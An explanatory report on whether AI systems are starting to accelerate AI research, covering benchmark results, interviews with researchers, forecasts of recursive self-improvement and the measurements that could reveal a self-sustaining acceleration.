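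Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made an unproductive choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. The improvement over five months is more informative, provided the judging model doesn't favour answers like its own.

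Other results are less favourable. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also cite a METR study that found many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming test, would not be accepted into the projects they were written for. For open-ended work, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra on four attempts at autonomous research, in which the AI systems showed weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

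Together, the tests show that AI does best when a computer can score each attempt quickly. AI could therefore speed up some kinds of algorithmic work, then stall when there are no more improvements to find in them. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely in easily checked fields such as programming and mathematics than across all abilities.

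### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The team found them through searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. About one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most AI researchers.

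Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they did not necessarily think the risk was likely. Seventeen described a similar path, in which coding assistants gradually become autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that and when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. This may be because the company researchers see better evidence, or because people who expect rapid progress choose to work at those companies.

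Forecasts differ for a similar reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and skilled forecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. They also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Such a system could work at the same pace as people do now, so Clark's forecast is not necessarily more optimistic about acceleration.

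Ord, who has studied the mathematics of these loops in more detail than most, said in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. He doubts that coding is the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and he sees no evidence yet that AI can do these things. Even if AI could replace researchers completely, he thinks progress might level off as problems became more complex or as it reached fundamental limits. He compares this to mathematics, where calculators took over work that had filled about half of a mathematician's time but did not cause a singularity.

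Ord thinks much depends on whether AI advances mainly through small changes that researchers test and keep if they work, or through rare new ideas. If small changes are enough, he thinks growth could be explosive, and he can't rule out that it will happen within months. His median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science, is 2038. His 80 per cent range runs from about three years to more than a century.

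Anthropic, by contrast, argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, that most progress in between is incremental, and that Claude now does this incremental work well. However, Gundlach and colleagues traced 91 per cent of the efficiency gain in their experiments to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. If that holds more widely, AI could do most of the work of AI research while most of the progress still came from people. The experiments covered only pretraining, though, and small improvements may matter more in later stages of training.

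### What an acceleration would look like

The clearest sign of an acceleration would be faster growth in capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth in training compute and the usual rate of algorithmic progress are enough to explain this rise without an acceleration. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, more than the 14 observed.

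A modest acceleration could still be under way. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the index would rise about seven points a year faster than it does now. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is often two or three points either way, so the change might take most of a year to show. New research also takes months to reach a released model.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also calls an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest signal of acceleration, and suggests watching revenue and the price of compute. If algorithms improved much faster than companies could add chips, each chip would do more valuable work and its rental price should rise. Prices may have started rising, but ordinary growth in demand would also raise them. He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough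 to speed up progress greatly.

Bigger budgets could also produce any of these signs. To detect an acceleration that AI sustains by itself, researchers have to separate AI's contribution from the growth of hardware and staff.

| Measurement | Evidence for self-sustaining acceleration | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Growth speeds up while compute and staff grow no faster than before | Growth stays linear as AI takes over more of the research |
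| Research effort per index point | Above about 15%, and rising with each new model | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Falls faster each year, including in training runs of constant size | Falls faster only when training runs grow |
| Progress when a company's compute stops growing | Continues to speed up | Slows within months |

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of the effect in the second row. A company could assign some researchers its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much research each group completes. The models would have to be well apart on the index, because a one-point gap would probably produce a difference too small to detect. With a five-point gap, the group with the better model should complete about 2.2 times as much research if the effect is at the threshold, and 1.5 times as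 much if it is 9 per cent per point.

The last row gives the most direct test of whether the loop can work without more hardware, but there are no data for it. Every company measurement so far comes from a period when computing capacity was growing several-fold a year.

A result below the threshold would not rule out a short burst either. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a single large jump in research labour can fit three years of progress into one even if the pace rises no further, though Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Before such a jump in labour, the loop could look weak in every measurement, because people would still be doing the tasks that slowed everything else.

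Outsiders may also learn of an acceleration late. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Ten of the 25 mentioned scarce compute as a reason, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.
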